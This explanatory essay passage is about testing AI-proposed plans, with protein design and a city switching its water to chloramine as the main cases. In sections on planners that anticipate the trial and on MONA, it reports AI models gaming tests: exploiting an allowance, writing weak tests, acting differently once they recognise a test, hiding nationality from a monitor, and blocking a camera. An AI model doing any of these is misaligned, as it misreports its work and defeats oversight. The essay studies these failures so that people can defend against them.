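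凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news article on OpenAI's GPT-6 protein design preprint, reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed from scratch worked (about 11%), compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model. Small changes to something that already works are usually more likely to succeed than a new design, and results were much better when the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. In one set, 128 of 182 new sequences bound (70%), and in another, 179 of 272 did (66%).

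Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports similar work from August, in which Claude models found binding proteins for 14 of 15 targets. The laboratory that tested the designs, quoted in Wilke's *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (2026), reported that cells could make 95% of the 1,320 designs, but only 354 (27%) bound. A trial that checked only whether cells could make the protein would have passed more than three times as many designs as the full test.

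Protein design suits trials because a failed design harms nobody and researchers can discard it. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, independently of the others, 20 designs have a 90% chance of including at least one that binds. The tests are also fairly cheap per design. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, says testing Claude's proteins probably cost over $100,000, or about $75 each, on top of 12,500 hours of computing on specialized chips. A city can't try out 20 versions of its water supply in this way. Even for proteins, binding is only an early step towards a medicine, and it reveals little about whether the protein would be safe in a patient.

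### Planners that anticipate the trial

A planner that is more capable than its reviewers may find methods of doing well in a trial that they have not thought of. Training or instructions that favour passing the trial may be enough to cause this, even if the planner does not intend any harm.

Hu and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the driving tests. As a margin for error, the instructions let agents get home with slightly less energy than recommended, up to 0.6 litres less in a petrol car. Claude models cited this allowance, planned to use nearly all of it, and repeatedly exceeded it slightly. One run finished 0.63 litres below the recommended level. When the researchers deleted the sentence about the allowance but left the scoring unchanged, Claude Sonnet 5.5's energy failures on a set of 60 days fell from an average of 6.3 to 2.

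A model can also learn to make its own test easier. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a Gemini model to write tests for a program and then write the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. (Model exploitation has the same effect without the planner touching the test.)

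The planner may also recognize the trial and act differently in it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with ordinary software, not AI, which detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the excess by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

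Language models can recognize tests too, as GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's work on Deployment Simulation. Recognizing a test doesn't by itself show that a model will behave differently, but in Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after they recognized the simulation. A model that instead behaved better in tests would pass some that it should fail.

A fixed set of written instructions can't work differently in a trial unless the planner has included conditions that make it do so. Reviewers could therefore freeze the plan and have people carry it out without the AI's help. This makes the trial more trustworthy but gives up the AI's ability to adapt, which can greatly improve results. In the driving tests, the fixed plans finished 78.5% of days, while GPT-6 Sol finished 99.3% by adjusting as it went.

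Finally, a plan may cause harm after the last checkpoint. In the eight agents' driving runs without previews, 155 of 1,152 days ended in failure. On 94 of those days, the agent finished the errands and brought everyone home, and the only problem was too little energy for the next day. A check that ended with the return home would have passed all 94. The agents apparently neglected the next day rather than trying to hide anything, since a one-sentence reminder cut these failures by 40% to 68% in the three agents tested.

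Choosing plans by their trial results can make harm after the trial ends more likely. Suppose one plan gains 10 a year for ten years, and another gains 15 a year for three years and then loses 20 a year for seven. After a two-year trial, the second plan is ahead by 30 to 20. After ten years, the first has gained 100 and the second has lost 95. A planner that searches thousands of plans for the best two-year result will tend to find plans like the second one if they exist.

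### Changing a city's water disinfectant

Suppose an AI recommends that a city disinfect its water with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, instead of chlorine. Chloramine lasts longer in the pipes and produces lower levels of some harmful by-products. Washington, D.C. made this change in 2000. Chlorine had kept the lead deposits in the city's old pipes in a form that barely dissolves, but chloramine did not, and lead levels rose in many homes. Most residents did not find out until 2004.

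The city could try out the plan in four steps:

| Step | What it could reveal | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the pipe network | Places where the disinfectant would run low | Reactions that the model leaves out |
| Run the new water through old pipes for a year | Lead and rust that the water releases | Pipes unlike the samples, household plumbing, bacteria in distant parts of the network |
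| Switch one district for a year | Lead at people's taps, bacteria in summer, trouble at dialysis clinics | Districts with older pipes, rare reactions |
| Switch the whole city | Problems in other districts, many rare reactions | Illnesses that take decades to appear |

The pipe tests are probably the best value. They would have a good chance of exposing the lead problem before anyone drank the water, but only if the city dug up old lead pipes with their deposits still inside, because new lead pipes would not reproduce the problem.

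The results of the district trial depend heavily on which district the city picks. Suppose 5% of the city's homes have lead pipes, but only 0.5% do in a new suburb. If staff test 100 random homes in the suburb, there is a 61% chance that none of them has a lead pipe. In a district that matches the city average, the chance is 0.6%. An AI asked to minimize disruption might recommend the suburb without intending to avoid lead pipes. Someone other than the AI should therefore choose the district, and staff should deliberately include homes with lead pipes.

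The trial also has to run through a summer, because chloramine can release ammonia that feeds bacteria in warm water. Even then, a trial in a district of 20,000 people has only a 33% chance of including a case of an illness that affects one person in 50,000.

If something goes wrong, the city can go back to chlorine within days, but the deposits in the pipes may take months to settle again, and nothing can undo the harm to a child who has already absorbed lead. None of the four steps would reveal if a by-product of chloramine causes cancer after 20 years, so the city has to rely on chemistry, animal studies and reviewers' judgement for that risk.

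### Making trials harder to game

Putting the reversible steps first can reduce the damage. The city could keep its chlorine equipment and trained staff for several years after the switch. A planner told to minimize cost will probably leave out this expense, so reviewers have to require it.

Reviewers can also make the AI predict the results of each step and then score the predictions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. If the AI gives a 2% chance that lead will exceed the limit in the pipe tests, and it does, the score is

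(0.02 − 1)² = 0.96,

close to the worst possible score of 1. Anyone who had said 30% would score 0.49. A bad surprise in the pipe tests is a good reason to stop before the district trial, because it suggests that the AI is wrong about how the pipes behave.

Zhan and colleagues used this score to test whether people can predict a false clearance. They estimated failure risks from earlier trials, then applied the estimates unchanged to a new arrangement in which a door sensor switched a lamp. In eight sessions with controlled lighting, the estimates had an average Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.317 for assuming that nearly every software pass would hold. A simple record of each device's past delays did better still, at 0.034. In three earlier sessions under changing daylight, the estimates did better than the record, at 0.111 compared with 0.164, but three sessions are too few to settle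 which is better in such conditions.

Accurate forecasts at early steps are only limited evidence that later forecasts will be accurate. An AI could predict the results of the pipe tests and the district trial perfectly and still be wrong about cancer rates 20 years later, and nobody could check that last forecast in time to use the result.

Early markers, such as the concentration of by-products in the water, can give some warning of slow harms. But a planner with information about the marker may produce plans that improve only the marker, as the heart drugs in the CAST trial did. For example, if the rule is that lead must stay below a limit in 90% of sampled homes, a plan can pass while leaving dangerous levels in one home in twenty. Reviewers could also check the worst homes and keep some of their measurements secret from the planner.

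### Rewarding approval instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing how developers train the planner. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step includes all the rewards that follow it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the step itself, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model can therefore learn to take a step only because it makes a later test easier. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), replaces all the later rewards with a single judgement:

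r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be in future. A planner trained this way gains nothing from choosing an easy district for the water trial unless its overseers also think it is a good choice.

In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured score than the one trained ordinarily, but it wrote better programs. In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decide each case from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality without alerting a monitor, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions. In a simple grid game, ordinary training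 led an agent to block a camera so that it could score twice, and MONA prevented this too.

These were small experiments. The two with language models had only two steps, and the model they used, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is far behind the best current models. MONA also cannot prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as a misleading argument that persuades an overseer to approve a bad plan.

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's judgement with the outcome of a trial, in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application. The cheating returned because the model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out.

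A city could still use a trial to decide whether to go ahead with a plan, but training the planner on the result would bring back the original problem. Repeatedly rejecting plans that fail and asking for new ones has a similar but weaker effect, because it selects for plans that pass.

MONA's main drawback is that it loses good plans that people can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A planner trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

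### The case for better review

The water plan would take more than two years to reach the whole city. If the current by-products are causing cancers, some people will fall ill because of the delay. An AI can also write plans much faster than a city can test them in its limited number of districts, so reviewers have to reject most plans on paper. Money spent on better reviewers might therefore prevent more harm than another year of trials, particularly when the most serious harms would appear only after the last step.

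MONA also needs good review, because its approval is only as good as the overseers' foresight. Farquhar and colleagues note that evaluating a plan is usually easier than making one. They suggest keeping each step small enough for overseers to judge accurately, and say overseers could commission research teams or set up prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. But in the loan task, traders in such a market who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and might not mention that the model was cheating.

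A planner that is better than its reviewers may also be better at persuading them to approve a bad plan. Farquhar and colleagues warn that asking a model to explain its actions can make this kind of cheating more likely. A trial is the better check on anything the city can measure soon and safely, because how well the AI argues does not change the amount of lead that comes out of an old pipe.

Reviewers could guard against the slow harms by refusing any plan whose long-term safety they can't establish for themselves. The city might then keep using chlorine and reduce the by-products by filtering more organic matter out of the water first. That could cost more than the AI's plan, but engineers have much more experience with it.
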